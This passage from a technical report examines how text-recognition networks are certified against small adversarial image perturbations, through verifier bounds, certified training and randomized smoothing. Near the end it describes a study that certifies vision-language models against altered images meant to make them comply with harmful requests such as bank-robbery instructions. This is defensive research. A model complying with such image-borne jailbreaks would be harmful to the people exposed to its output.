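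The results for ViTSTR are odd. Adding a fifth block lowers the score by about one point or less at every budget, but adding a sixth lowers it by 12 points at a budget of 0.005. Accumulated errors could grow faster than the number of blocks, but a jump this large looks more like a difference between two training runs. Shao and colleagues give results for only one network per depth, so their results don't show how much the figures would vary if the same design were trained again.

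Adding a sixth block to ViTSTR removes most of the transformer design's advantage over CTC. The six-block model is 12 points behind the five-layer CTC model at 0.003 and only 4 points ahead at 0.005.

### Less robust, or only harder to prove?

Shao and colleagues report no attacks on these images, so a low percentage certified may reflect either harmful perturbations or loose bounds.

Attacks on other recognisers can't fill this gap. *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition* (2018) reports success rates above 99.9% against a CTC recogniser, but its attack minimises the size of the change instead of keeping it within a fixed budget. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *What Machines See Is Not What They Get*, also fooled text recognisers, but not the ones that STR-Cert certifies. A third attack does show that being a transformer doesn't make a recogniser robust. In *Vulnerability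 Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), perturbations smaller than 0.01 gave TrOCR, a transformer recogniser, a character error rate of 1, or as many errors as there are characters in the correct text.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024), the longer paper on the GenBaB verifier, provides better evidence on loose bounds. It compares several verifiers on the same image classifiers and reports how many images an attack failed to break. The older verifier in the table is Prover in the first three rows and DeepT in the other four. Prover is the source of STR-Cert's LSTM bounds.

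| Network | Older verifier | α,β-CROWN without branching | GenBaB | Not broken by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, MNIST | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM with 32 units, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| LSTM with 64 units, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 3 | 72 | 92 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads, CIFAR-10 | 0 | 11 | 65 | 72 |
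| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 7 | 56 | 69 |

In the first row, Prover certified 63% of the images as robust, but the true share was between 84% and 98%, so it missed at least 21 robust images. A reader could not have inferred that range from the 63% alone. The bounds can loosen at more points in the text recognisers, because their LSTM comes after a rectification module and five convolutional layers.

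The CIFAR-10 rows leave out the images that plain CROWN could already certify, which partly explains the low numbers in the first two columns. The third column is more informative. On the transformers, GenBaB certified 73% to 90% of the images that the attack could not break, but on the two CIFAR-10 LSTMs it certified only 20% and 14%. Nearly all of the gain on the transformers came from splitting ReLUs. When the verifier split only ReLUs, it still certified 47, 70, 63 and 55 images on the four networks.

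ViTSTR's blocks also contain ReLUs, which STR-Cert does not split. A verifier that split them might certify many more images, especially at 0.01, where the mean is 25.8%. It might help the LSTM-based models less, which would widen ViTSTR's lead in certificates without showing whether the LSTM-based models are less robust.

DeepPoly's own bounds can be just as misleading, because they can fail to certify many images that are robust. On a small convolutional network with sigmoid activations, DeepPoly certified 30 of 100 images and GenBaB certified 92, while the attack failed on 97. STR-Cert extends DeepPoly, but the networks it certifies use ReLU in their convolutional layers, where the bounds may be tighter.

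### Which comparisons between designs hold up?

The softmax refinement, which makes the attention weights add up to 1, raised the percentage certified on all six datasets for both the attention model and ViTSTR. The networks stayed the same, so the gains come from a better verifier. Their size is harder to judge because Shao and colleagues plot the averages obtained without the refinement but don't list the numbers.

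At 0.005, STR-Cert proves more about this ViTSTR than about this CTC model, and differences in clean accuracy are unlikely to reverse that. To match ViTSTR's certified accuracy, the CTC model would have to read about 1.4 times as many images correctly as ViTSTR. On CUTE, ViTSTR must have read at least 69% of the images correctly to fill its sample, so the CTC model would have needed about 98%, far above the 74% of the best model in 2019. At 0.003 the order is much less secure, because ViTSTR would draw level if it read 2% more words correctly than the CTC model.

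Model size does not explain ViTSTR's lead either. Based on the listed layer sizes, each transformer block has roughly 150,000 parameters, so the four-block ViTSTR has about 600,000. It is closer in size to the CTC model than the five-block version is, yet it certifies slightly more images than the five-block version.

Shao and colleagues attribute the CTC model's lower figures to the products of gates in its LSTM and the depth that unrolling adds. This is plausible, given how those bounds loosen. But the CTC model also has a rectification module, which ViTSTR lacks, and a different decoder and training schedule. Because the experiment changed all of these at once, it doesn't show that the LSTM caused the lower figures, let alone that transformers are more robust than LSTMs.

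CTC recognisers such as SVTR consist of only a visual model and a linear classifier, with no LSTM in between, according to the project page for *SVTRv2*. *SVTRv2* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that its CTC model surpasses most encoder-decoder recognisers in both accuracy and speed. Certifying a small network of this kind would show whether a CTC decoder does well without an LSTM. Such a network might do better than ViTSTR, because it would keep CTC's tolerance for harmless label changes and avoid the long chain of LSTM bounds.

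The comparison between the CTC and attention models is cleaner because both have the same rectification module, similar convolutional layers, and an LSTM after them. The attention decoder then adds a second LSTM and a softmax, and its output is wrong if any label before the end marker is wrong. The gap of 6 to 13 points is too consistent to be chance, but this gap, too, could come from looser bounds alone.

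Clean accuracy could matter at the smallest budget, 0.001. If the CTC model read 80% of images correctly and the attention model 85%, their certified accuracy at that budget would be about equal. To match the CTC model at 0.003, the attention model would need to read 97% correctly, and at 0.005 it would fall short even if it read every image correctly.

The LSTM-based models lose more certificates on long words than ViTSTR does, which fits the explanation that the bounds loosen along the sequence. But their larger loss could also come from real weaknesses, such as a shortage of frames in the CTC model. Attacking words of each length would show whether the models' actual robustness falls as steeply as their certified robustness.

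#### Running time

STR-Cert took an average of 49 seconds per image for the CTC model, 92 for the attention model and 14 for ViTSTR, or about 16, 31 and 5 hours for the 1,200 images at one budget. ViTSTR was the fastest to certify even though it is the larger network. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the LSTM layers, of which the CTC model has one and the attention model has two.

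These times are informative about the verifier whether or not the networks are robust, but the same designs could take different times with another verifier. Prover's bounds require a linear program for each plane, and a verifier with simple formulas for LSTM products could narrow the gap. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* recommends against comparing average times when two verifiers solve different sets of images, and plots the number of certified images against the time limit instead. STR-Cert's average times can also mislead, because its procedure for CTC stops as soon as one frame has four possible labels, and images that fail early can lower the average.

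### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Shao and colleagues wrote that they would release their code as open source with the final version of the paper, but no public release appears to exist. No one appears to have repeated the experiment or published certificates for another text recogniser, so all the figures above depend on one implementation.

Later studies of text-reading systems measure robustness by sampling. *SETA* (2026), a framework for tracing failures in systems made of several models, adds disturbances such as noise, blur and fog to images and compares what EasyOCR and similar recognisers read before and after. A test passes if the two strings are at most two edits apart, so reading "fly" as "ly" after the disturbance would pass.

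*How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) tests both vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and systems that extract the text and pass it to a language model. One of its measures is a worst-case ratio, the accuracy under the most harmful disturbance tested divided by the accuracy on clean images. If accuracy falls from 80% on clean images to 60% under that disturbance, the ratio is 0.75.

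This worst case is much weaker than the one in a certificate, because it is the worst average over a finite list of disturbances, while a certificate covers the worst perturbation for each image. If the network misreads one quarter of the images under blur and a different quarter under fog, it still reads three quarters correctly under each disturbance, but for only half of the images does it read both the blurred and the foggy version correctly.

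## Can training make a text recogniser easier to certify?

Training can raise the share of certified images by making the network more robust, or by tightening the bounds on its outputs so that a verifier can prove more of the robustness the network already has.

Let L(I') be the training loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct text a high probability on the image I'. Ordinary training lowers the loss on the original images. Robust training should lower the worst-case loss, the largest value of L(I') in the perturbation region. Computing that value exactly is as hard as complete verification, so training methods replace it with something smaller or something larger:

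L(I_adv) ≤ max L(I') ≤ L_upper

**Adversarial training** minimises the loss on an attacked image I_adv, whereas **certified training** minimises an upper bound on the loss that holds for every image in the perturbation region.

### Training on attacked images

Shao and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack each training image. PGD changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, moves any pixel that has left the perturbation region back to its edge, and repeats. They ran ten such steps, then trained the network on the attacked image with the usual loss.

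Shao and colleagues trained all three designs at strengths from 0 (ordinary training) to 0.1, where strength is the attack's perturbation budget. They then certified the networks at a budget of 0.003 and averaged the results over the test datasets. They first trained ViTSTR on unaltered images, which made its training more stable.

Adversarial training considerably increased the percentage certified but lowered accuracy. For the CTC and attention models, accuracy dropped markedly once the training strength exceeded 0.05, while the percentage certified barely rose. ViTSTR reached this point at about 0.025. Shao and colleagues plot the results without giving exact figures, so the size of the gain is unclear.

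These strengths are 8 to 17 times the certified budget. Training against larger changes probably helps because it gives the network wider margins at 0.003, so it can be certified even with looser bounds.

The percentage certified also overstates the benefit of strong training, because it excludes misread images and strong training makes the network misread more of them. Suppose stronger training lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% and raises the percentage certified from 70% to 75%. Certified accuracy then falls from 56% to 52.5%. The best training strength for certified accuracy may therefore be lower than it appears in the plot.

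Shao and colleagues don't state which strengths they used for the networks in their main comparison. If the strengths differed between designs, part of the difference in certificates could come from training.

On image classifiers, adversarial training alone produces far fewer certificates. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a branch-and-bound verifier on the first 500 test images for several classifiers trained with PGD. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, the verifier certified only 1.2% of the images, although attacks on the full test set left 73% correctly classified. This is stronger evidence than the test by Melis and colleagues, which certified none of its ten images.

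The recognisers may do better partly because their budget is smaller. If both budgets use pixel values from 0 to 1, the recognisers' 0.003 is less than half of 2/255 (about 0.0078). On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, De Palma's adversarially trained classifier reached 17.4% at 1/255 (about 0.0039).

### Training on interval bounds

Most certified training uses interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every neuron, one layer at a time. If the inputs of a linear layer have centres μ and can move by up to r in either direction, the outputs have

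centre = Wμ + b

radius = |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an increasing function such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, IBP applies the function to both ends of the range. From the final ranges, it computes a lower bound m_k on the margin over each rival label k. The interval loss is

L_upper = log(1 + Σ exp(−m_k))

For a network with two labels, the losses might be as follows.

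| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| Attacked image | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| True worst case | 1.2 | 0.26 |
| Interval bound | −0.5 | 0.97 |

Certified training changes the weights until the interval bound improves, even though the label was already safe, because its loss is 0.97. The adversarial training loss is only 0.20, which leaves little to correct.

Training a recogniser to have tighter interval bounds lowers its clean accuracy. Interval bounds miss cancellations. For example, when a network adds x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, x₂ cancels, but the bounds still include its variation. Training can tighten the bounds by shrinking the weights or avoiding such combinations, but the network may need larger weights or these combinations to tell similar images apart.

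Linear bounds capture such cancellations, yet networks trained on them generally perform worse than networks trained with IBP. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier work: tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise, and IBP training produces networks on which interval bounds are fairly tight. A looser bound can therefore work better for training, though a tighter one is still preferable for verifying the trained network.

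IBP also takes only about twice as much computation per batch as ordinary training, whereas a ten-step PGD attack takes about 11 times as much. However, wide intervals can make training unstable at the start, so most methods increase the perturbation budget gradually from zero.

### What the newest methods achieve

Recent methods combine both kinds of training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

(1 − α)·L(I_adv) + α·L_upper

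The weight α sets the balance between accuracy and ease of certification. SABR instead applies IBP to a small box around the attacked image. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark for certified training, explains that the attack underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. Neither training loss is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network.

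Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network trained only on attacked images. De Palma's CC-Dist trains a second network, the student, to reproduce the numbers that enter the teacher's last layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the student sees the attacked image and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one. AD-CERT adds this term to the interval loss:

(1 − α)·KL(teacher on I ‖ student on I_adv) + α·L_upper

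KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

The next table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent. The first row shows De Palma's teachers, whose certified accuracy was measured on 500 images. The other rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
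|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 88.2 / 1.2 | 78.2 / 0.0 | 47.2 / 17.4 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |

A little certified training makes a network much easier to certify when the perturbation budget is small. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT gives the interval loss a weight of only 0.01. Its student network is about 9 points less accurate on clean images than its teacher, but it can be certified on nearly two thirds of the test images.

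The losses developed since IBP training appeared in 2018 have added little to certified accuracy at 8/255. SortNet, which is designed so that its output cannot change faster than its input, reaches 40.4% at that radius, well above every method in the table. Larger datasets are also difficult. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% clean and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255.

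The small differences between methods depend heavily on tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four older methods with the same number of trials, 300 per benchmark. They compared the methods' Pareto fronts, the sets of networks for which more clean accuracy means less certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one method from 2020 beat its best published clean accuracy by nearly 6 points. At 8/255, all four methods performed similarly, and plain IBP was among the best when clean accuracy mattered most.

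Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune on the test images. When the team tuned on held-out training images instead, the fronts on CIFAR-10 were worse for every method. AD-CERT's lead of 0.3 to 0.5 points in certified accuracy over CC-Dist is therefore weak evidence that AD-CERT is the better method, especially as CC-Dist has higher clean accuracy in all three columns.

Small budgets are the relevant ones for text recognition. Shao and colleagues certified at budgets from 0.001 to 0.01, a range that includes 1/255 and 2/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1. The newer methods improve most on plain IBP at those two budgets.

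### A worst-case loss for CTC

The interval loss above applies to a single label, but a CTC recogniser is trained on strings, and many paths (sequences of one label per frame) collapse to the same string. The following derivation of an upper bound on the recogniser's worst-case loss is original to this report.

Let p_{t,c}(I') be the probability of label c at frame t. The CTC loss for the correct string w is

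L(I') = −log Σ_π Π_t p_{t,π_t}(I')

where the sum runs over all paths π that collapse to w. The bound takes three steps.

1. For each frame t and each label c that occurs in w, and for the blank, use IBP to compute lower bounds m_k on the margins of c over all other labels k. Then q_{t,c} = 1/(1 + Σ_k exp(−m_k)) is a lower bound on p_{t,c}(I') for every image in the region.
2. Replace each p with its q in the CTC sum. All the factors are non-negative, so no product can increase, and neither can the sum.
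3. Take the negative logarithm. A smaller probability gives a larger loss, so the result is at least L(I') for every image in the region.

The usual CTC forward sum avoids listing the paths by moving through the frames and adding up the probabilities of all partial paths that have produced the same characters and end in the same way. It also works with the lower bounds, because it doesn't require the values at a frame to add up to 1.

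For "fly", step 1 needs bounds for four labels per frame, each with 41 margins. This makes 164 margins per frame, compared with 1,722 if step 1 had to bound every label.

#### An example with two frames

Suppose the only labels are a and the blank, and the correct string is "a". On the original image, the probability of a is 0.8 at frame 1 and 0.3 at frame 2. Within the perturbation region, each of these probabilities can rise or fall by up to 0.1. The lower bounds are 0.7 for a and 0.1 for the blank at frame 1, and 0.2 for a and 0.6 for the blank at frame 2.

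| Path | Original image | With lower bounds |
|---|---|---|
| a, a | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| a, blank | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| blank, a | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Loss | 0.15 | 0.54 |

No image in the region can have a loss above 0.54. Using only the most likely path would give a looser bound of −log 0.42 = 0.87. The full sum also counts the other paths, so training would put a smaller penalty on label changes that leave the string intact.

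The bound is still loose. The string is wrong only if both frames are blank, which has a probability of at most 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The true worst-case loss is therefore at most −log 0.76 = 0.27. The sum of lower bounds gives a looser bound because it includes only 0.8 of the probability at each frame.

A backward calculation can recover some of the loss. For each state that a partial path can reach, it computes the smallest probability of completing the string, using label probabilities that stay within their limits and add up to 1. In the example, a path that starts with a is certain to succeed, and one that starts with a blank succeeds with probability at least 0.2. The worst choice at frame 1 is 0.7 for a and 0.3 for the blank, which gives

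0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76

This matches the limit above. In longer strings, the calculation may use different probabilities for different states at the same frame, although a single image determines them all. The result is therefore still sound but may be too pessimistic. The calculation also requires upper bounds on the label probabilities.

#### From the loss to a certificate

A low worst-case loss does not certify the string, because greedy decoding may not return the most probable string. In the earlier beam search example, "a" had a probability of 0.51, a loss of only 0.67, yet greedy decoding returned an empty string. After training, a verifier still has to check which labels can score highest at each frame.

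The new loss could replace L_upper in MTL-IBP, and the other term would be the ordinary CTC loss on an attacked image. When the perturbation budget is zero, the lower bounds equal the actual probabilities and the new loss equals the ordinary CTC loss, so training could start at zero and increase the budget gradually.

The other two designs need no sum over paths. For ViTSTR, adding the interval losses of all labels up to the end marker gives an upper bound on the loss for the whole string. The same holds for an attention decoder if training feeds it the correct earlier labels, as is common.

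The layers before the decoder are likely to make certified training more difficult than the loss does. Interval bounds would have to pass through the rectification module and then the LSTM or attention layers, where they can widen quickly. A CTC recogniser with only convolutional layers would be an easier first test because it resembles the classifiers on which certified training already works.

Nobody appears to have published a text recogniser trained with any certified loss. The recognisers in STR-Cert had only adversarial training. Related work has applied certified training beyond image classification. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) trained language classifiers on a weighted sum of the normal loss and an IBP upper bound, while gradually widening the input ranges. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) bounds a worst-case loss for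 variational autoencoders, whose outputs are probability distributions instead of class labels.

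## Can random sampling certify recognisers that are too large for computed bounds?

Randomized smoothing can certify a recogniser of any size because it needs only the recogniser's outputs. It runs the recogniser on many noisy copies of an image and counts the answers, so it doesn't have to compute bounds layer by layer. Nobody appears to have published such certificates for a text recogniser yet, so the evidence comes from image classifiers, segmentation models and vision-language models.

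### From noisy copies to a radius

Let f be a recogniser together with its decoder. The smoothed recogniser g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel and returns the string that f then produces most often. If f produces this string with probability p, and p is above one half, g returns the same string for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved this result and showed that no larger radius is possible if p is all that is known about f. (Jeremy Cohen, the first author, is not the Cohen who certified runway detection.)

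The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the perturbed image. A small perturbation moves the cloud only slightly, so most of the two clouds overlap and the winning string cannot lose many votes. In the worst case, f changes its answer across a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation δ. The winner's share then falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

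For example, with σ = 0.25, p = 0.99 and pixels from 0 to 1, a perturbation of size 0.3 cannot reduce the share below 0.87. The share can fall to one half only if the perturbation's size is at least 0.58. Changing all 2,000 pixels of a strip by ε gives an L2 norm of ε√2000, or about 45ε, so the ball of radius 0.58 contains every perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 0.013. The largest L∞ budget that Shao and colleagues tested in STR-Cert was 0.01.

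The theorem holds for any function f, even a random one. It therefore covers recognisers with rectification modules, stacked bidirectional LSTMs, beam search, lexicons and language models. Rounding errors inside the network don't invalidate the guarantee because they are part of f, but the computer must still generate and add the noise accurately.

The certificate applies only to g. Running f once on the plain image gives no guarantee, so the deployed system must also take a vote over random samples.

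### How many samples does a certificate need?

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in three steps:

1. Read a small number of noisy copies (they used 100) and guess the winner.
2. Read a large number of new copies (they used 100,000) and count how often the guess appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on p, and insert it into the formula for R. If the bound is not above one half, return no certificate.

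Step 2 uses new copies to prevent bias, since a string that won by luck in the first batch has no such advantage in the second.

The next table assumes that 99% of the copies in step 2 agree, again with σ = 0.25 and a strip of 2,000 pixels. The lower bound holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Samples | Lower bound on p | L2 radius | L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.34 | 0.0075 |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.49 | 0.0111 |
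| 100,000 | 0.989 | 0.57 | 0.0128 |

The first 100 samples give more than half of the radius that 100,000 would give. But even if all the copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed 1.5σ with 100 samples or 3.8σ with 100,000.

The confidence level means that, for each image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large, a risk that computed bounds do not carry. Across the 1,200 images that Shao and colleagues certified at one budget, about one invalid certificate would be unsurprising.

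On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, a smoothed ResNet-50 classified 67% of unperturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. Certifying one image took 110 seconds. Prediction took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples, but g abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%.

### What the change of norm costs

An L2 certificate can miss most of a recogniser's L∞ robustness. For example, an E may differ from an F only in its bottom bar. If the bar covers 12 pixels and ink and background are 0.5 apart, the L2 distance between the two images is 0.5 × √12 = 1.73. The certified balls around the images cannot overlap, because g has to read one as E and the other as F. If the balls have equal radii, each radius is at most 0.87, which corresponds to an L∞ budget of 0.019.

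An L∞ attacker needs 13 times as much, because making the image equally close to both letters requires changing each pixel of the bar by 0.25. The conversion wastes most of the radius because it allows for changes to all 2,000 pixels, although only 12 matter here. This factor of 13 is √(2000/12), whatever the contrast. If the ink and background differ by only 0.1, smoothing cannot certify a budget above 0.004 for both letters, even with an ideal recogniser, while an ideal verifier for computed bounds could certify almost 0.05.

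The loss grows with the number of pixels, which is why Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, consider smoothing certificates for norms other than L2 too small to be useful. The loss is smaller for a text strip, where the divisor is 45, than for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, where it is 388.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a higher-resolution image tolerates more noise. Doubling the height and width of a strip gives four pixels for every one, and averaging them halves the noise. σ can therefore double, which doubles the L2 radius and offsets the larger divisor. This doesn't help with a page, which has more letters but no more pixels per letter. For a page as large as 500 strips, the divisor is 1,000, and an L2 radius of 0.58 covers a budget of only 0.0006. It is better to cut the page into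 words and certify each one, provided the attack cannot move the cuts.

### The whole string as one class

The simplest way to smooth a recogniser is to treat every possible string as a class and count exact matches. R then depends on how often the most common answer occurs, and for a single word this could be most of the time. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, dismiss this method for free-form answers because the number of possible answers is enormous, but that number does not appear in the formula for R.

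Length is the main difficulty, because changing one letter makes a different string. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) simulated a model with 100 outputs, one of which was five times as error-prone as the others. Treating all the outputs as one class failed even at very low error rates. With an error rate of 1% for 99 outputs and 5% for the other, all 100 are right in only 0.99^99 × 0.95 = 35% of noisy copies.

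The table below gives the L∞ budget for a word whose letters fail independently under noise, with σ = 0.25 and no allowance for sampling error. The last column assumes a separate vote on each letter.

| Copies in which a given letter is right | Whole string, 4 letters | Whole string, 11 letters | Separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0098 | 0.0070 | 0.0130 |
| 95% | 0.0050 | 0.0010 | 0.0092 |
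| 90% | 0.0022 | none | 0.0072 |

If the errors instead fall on the same noisy copies, the recogniser reads the whole string correctly as often as it does the individual letters. Real recognisers probably lie between these two cases, since noise can spoil one letter in a copy and leave the others readable.

### A separate vote at every frame

Separate votes at each frame can also certify the exact string, because if every frame's winner is stable up to some radius, so is the string the winners form. Fischer and colleagues developed this approach for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image.

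A single unstable pixel would prevent certification of the whole image. The method therefore sets a threshold τ of at least one half and abstains on any pixel where it can't show that the most likely class's probability exceeds τ. The remaining pixels are all certified to the same radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ).

The other problem is that running many tests makes a chance error more likely. If each of N tests has an error probability of α, the chance of at least one error can be as high as Nα. The Bonferroni correction therefore tests each pixel at level α/N. Each test produces a p-value, and a small p-value is strong evidence that the winner's probability exceeds τ. The Holm correction gains some power by sorting these p-values. It compares the smallest with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1), and so on, and stops at the first failure.

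Fischer and colleagues tested the method on 100 images each from Cityscapes (street scenes) and Pascal Context (varied photographs). With σ = 0.25, τ = 0.75 and 100 samples, the L2 radius was 0.17. The table shows their results for a network that ran at half resolution.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, trained on noise | Accuracy, certified | Abstentions | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
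| Cityscapes | 96% | 89% | 88% | 6% | 76 |
| Pascal Context | 74% | 47% | 48% | 9% | 16 |

Nearly all of the accuracy loss comes from training the network to cope with noise, not from voting or certification. However, a radius of 0.17 is small for images of this size. A Cityscapes image has 6.3 million colour values, so the radius corresponds to an L∞ budget of 0.00007, less than a fiftieth of a grey level. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on the same guarantee for individual pixels.

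A text recogniser has far fewer outputs, so the correction reduces the radius only slightly. For 21 frames and 1,000 unanimous samples, the largest possible radius falls from 2.46σ to 2.33σ.

Aligning the letters is a bigger obstacle. If an attention decoder drops the S from "STOP" in some noisy copies, all the later letters shift one place to the left and are counted in the wrong position. CTC frames stay tied to columns of the image, but noise may still move a letter's peak from one frame to the next. If the l in "fly" appears at frame 5 in half of the copies and at frame 6 in the other half, neither frame has a majority for l, even though every copy reads "fly" and a vote on the whole string would be unanimous. For CTC, it would make sense to try both per-frame and whole-string votes, with half of α for each, and to fix in advance which string the system outputs when they disagree.

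### A certified limit on edit distance

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, certify that the output cannot move far, instead of requiring it to stay the same. Their method works for any output with a suitable distance measure, and edit distance qualifies because it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. For a text recogniser, the steps would be:

1. Read many noisy copies of the image.
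2. Output the reading with the smallest median edit distance to all the readings. This is the centre.
3. Read new noisy copies and find a distance r from the centre that covers a large enough share of them.
4. Certify that no perturbation within the budget moves the output by more than 3r edits.

Step 3 requires a share high enough that more than half of the readings still lie within r of the old centre even after the worst perturbation. At least half of the same readings also lie close to the new centre. The two groups must share a reading, which limits the distance between the two centres. An exact search for the best centre would give a limit of 2r. Choosing the centre from the readings makes the search easy but raises the limit to 3r.

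For a strip of 2,000 pixels, σ = 0.25 and a budget of 0.005, the required share is about 84% if each batch has 10,000 samples and the overall confidence is 99%. If 84% of the readings match the centre exactly, r is 0 and the method certifies the exact string. If reaching 84% requires including readings one edit away, r is 1 and the limit is three edits, which is too loose to be useful for a three-letter word.

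A few edits affect a smaller share of a longer text, but longer text also needs a larger image. For a line of 50 characters on 10,000 pixels, 99.6% of the readings would have to lie within r edits. With r = 2, the limit is six edits, or 12% of the characters. Adding the errors in the original reading to this limit would give a certified limit on the line's character error rate.

Kumar and Goldstein demonstrated the method on outputs ranging from sets to images. *AdaptDel*, by Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), belongs to a different line of work that certifies classifiers against edits to a text input, whereas here the edits are in the output.

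### Combining transcripts by vote

Speech recognition has the same alignment problem and an established tool for it, ROVER, which lines up several transcripts of the same recording and takes a vote at each position. For the readings "STOP", "TOP" and "STOR", it leaves a gap before the T of "TOP", and the vote gives "STOP", although only one of them is correct. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) combines this kind of voting with noise to defend speech recognisers.

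The vote can make a system more robust, but the formula for R does not apply to it directly. The formula requires an independent answer from each noisy copy to a fixed question, such as "Is the string STOP?" In ROVER, the positions being voted on depend on the whole batch of transcripts, so adding one transcript can change the question for the others.

If every reading were aligned with one reference string, each could be checked for the same things, such as whether it keeps the reference's second letter. But a deployed system would have to choose the reference from the attacked image, and might choose a different one than it would from the clean image. Center smoothing avoids this problem because its proof directly compares the outputs for the clean and attacked images.

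### One perturbation has to attack every letter

Separate certificates assume the worst perturbation for each output, but an attacker has to use the same perturbation for all outputs. **Collective certificates** use this constraint.

For example, suppose each of 11 letters depends only on its own part of the strip, and an attacker must change that part by at least 0.3 in L2 norm to alter the letter. With a total L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can alter any single letter, so certifying each letter separately certifies none of them. But altering k letters takes a total change of at least 0.3√k, which is 0.42 for two letters and 0.52 for three. Any perturbation within the budget therefore leaves at least nine letters unchanged.

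According to Fischer and colleagues, Schuchardt and others extended smoothing in this way in 2021, and their method suits graphs, where an attacker can modify only certain parts. Fischer and colleagues add that it suits segmentation less well, because modern segmentation networks use information from the whole image. Recognisers with bidirectional LSTMs or attention do too, so the method would better suit a CTC recogniser with only convolutional layers.

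This argument has less scope under an L∞ budget because each pixel has its own allowance, so attacking one letter doesn't reduce the budget for the next. A collective certificate can then help only where two changes need conflicting values of the same pixels, as in the earlier "fly" example, where the blank could replace either f but not both.

### Smoothing a vision-language model

Seferis and colleagues applied smoothing to models with billions of parameters. Such a model may phrase the same answer in many ways, so they used a second language model, called the oracle, to group the answers. The oracle can sort answers into harmful and harmless, match them to a robot's list of commands, or check whether two answers mean the same thing.

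Their experiments used only the first kind of grouping. They took a published collection of harmful requests, such as asking for instructions for robbing a bank, each paired with an image that an attacker can alter to make the model comply. LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion parameters) answered each request with many noisy copies of its image, and Gemma 2 (9 billion) classified the answers. A certificate means that the majority verdict stays "harmless" for every perturbation of the image within the radius. The wording of the answer can still change, so the certificate would not cover a transcription.

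The main practical result concerns the number of samples. For models whose winning answer usually has a probability above 0.7, Seferis and colleagues derive the approximate share of the ideal radius that n samples achieve:

1 − 1.64·z/√n

For 99.9% confidence, z is 3.29, which gives 46% with 100 samples, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. In the experiments with σ = 0.5, using 100 samples instead of 10,000 roughly halved the radius and reduced certified accuracy by about 15%. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters, followed the same pattern.

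#### When the oracle makes mistakes

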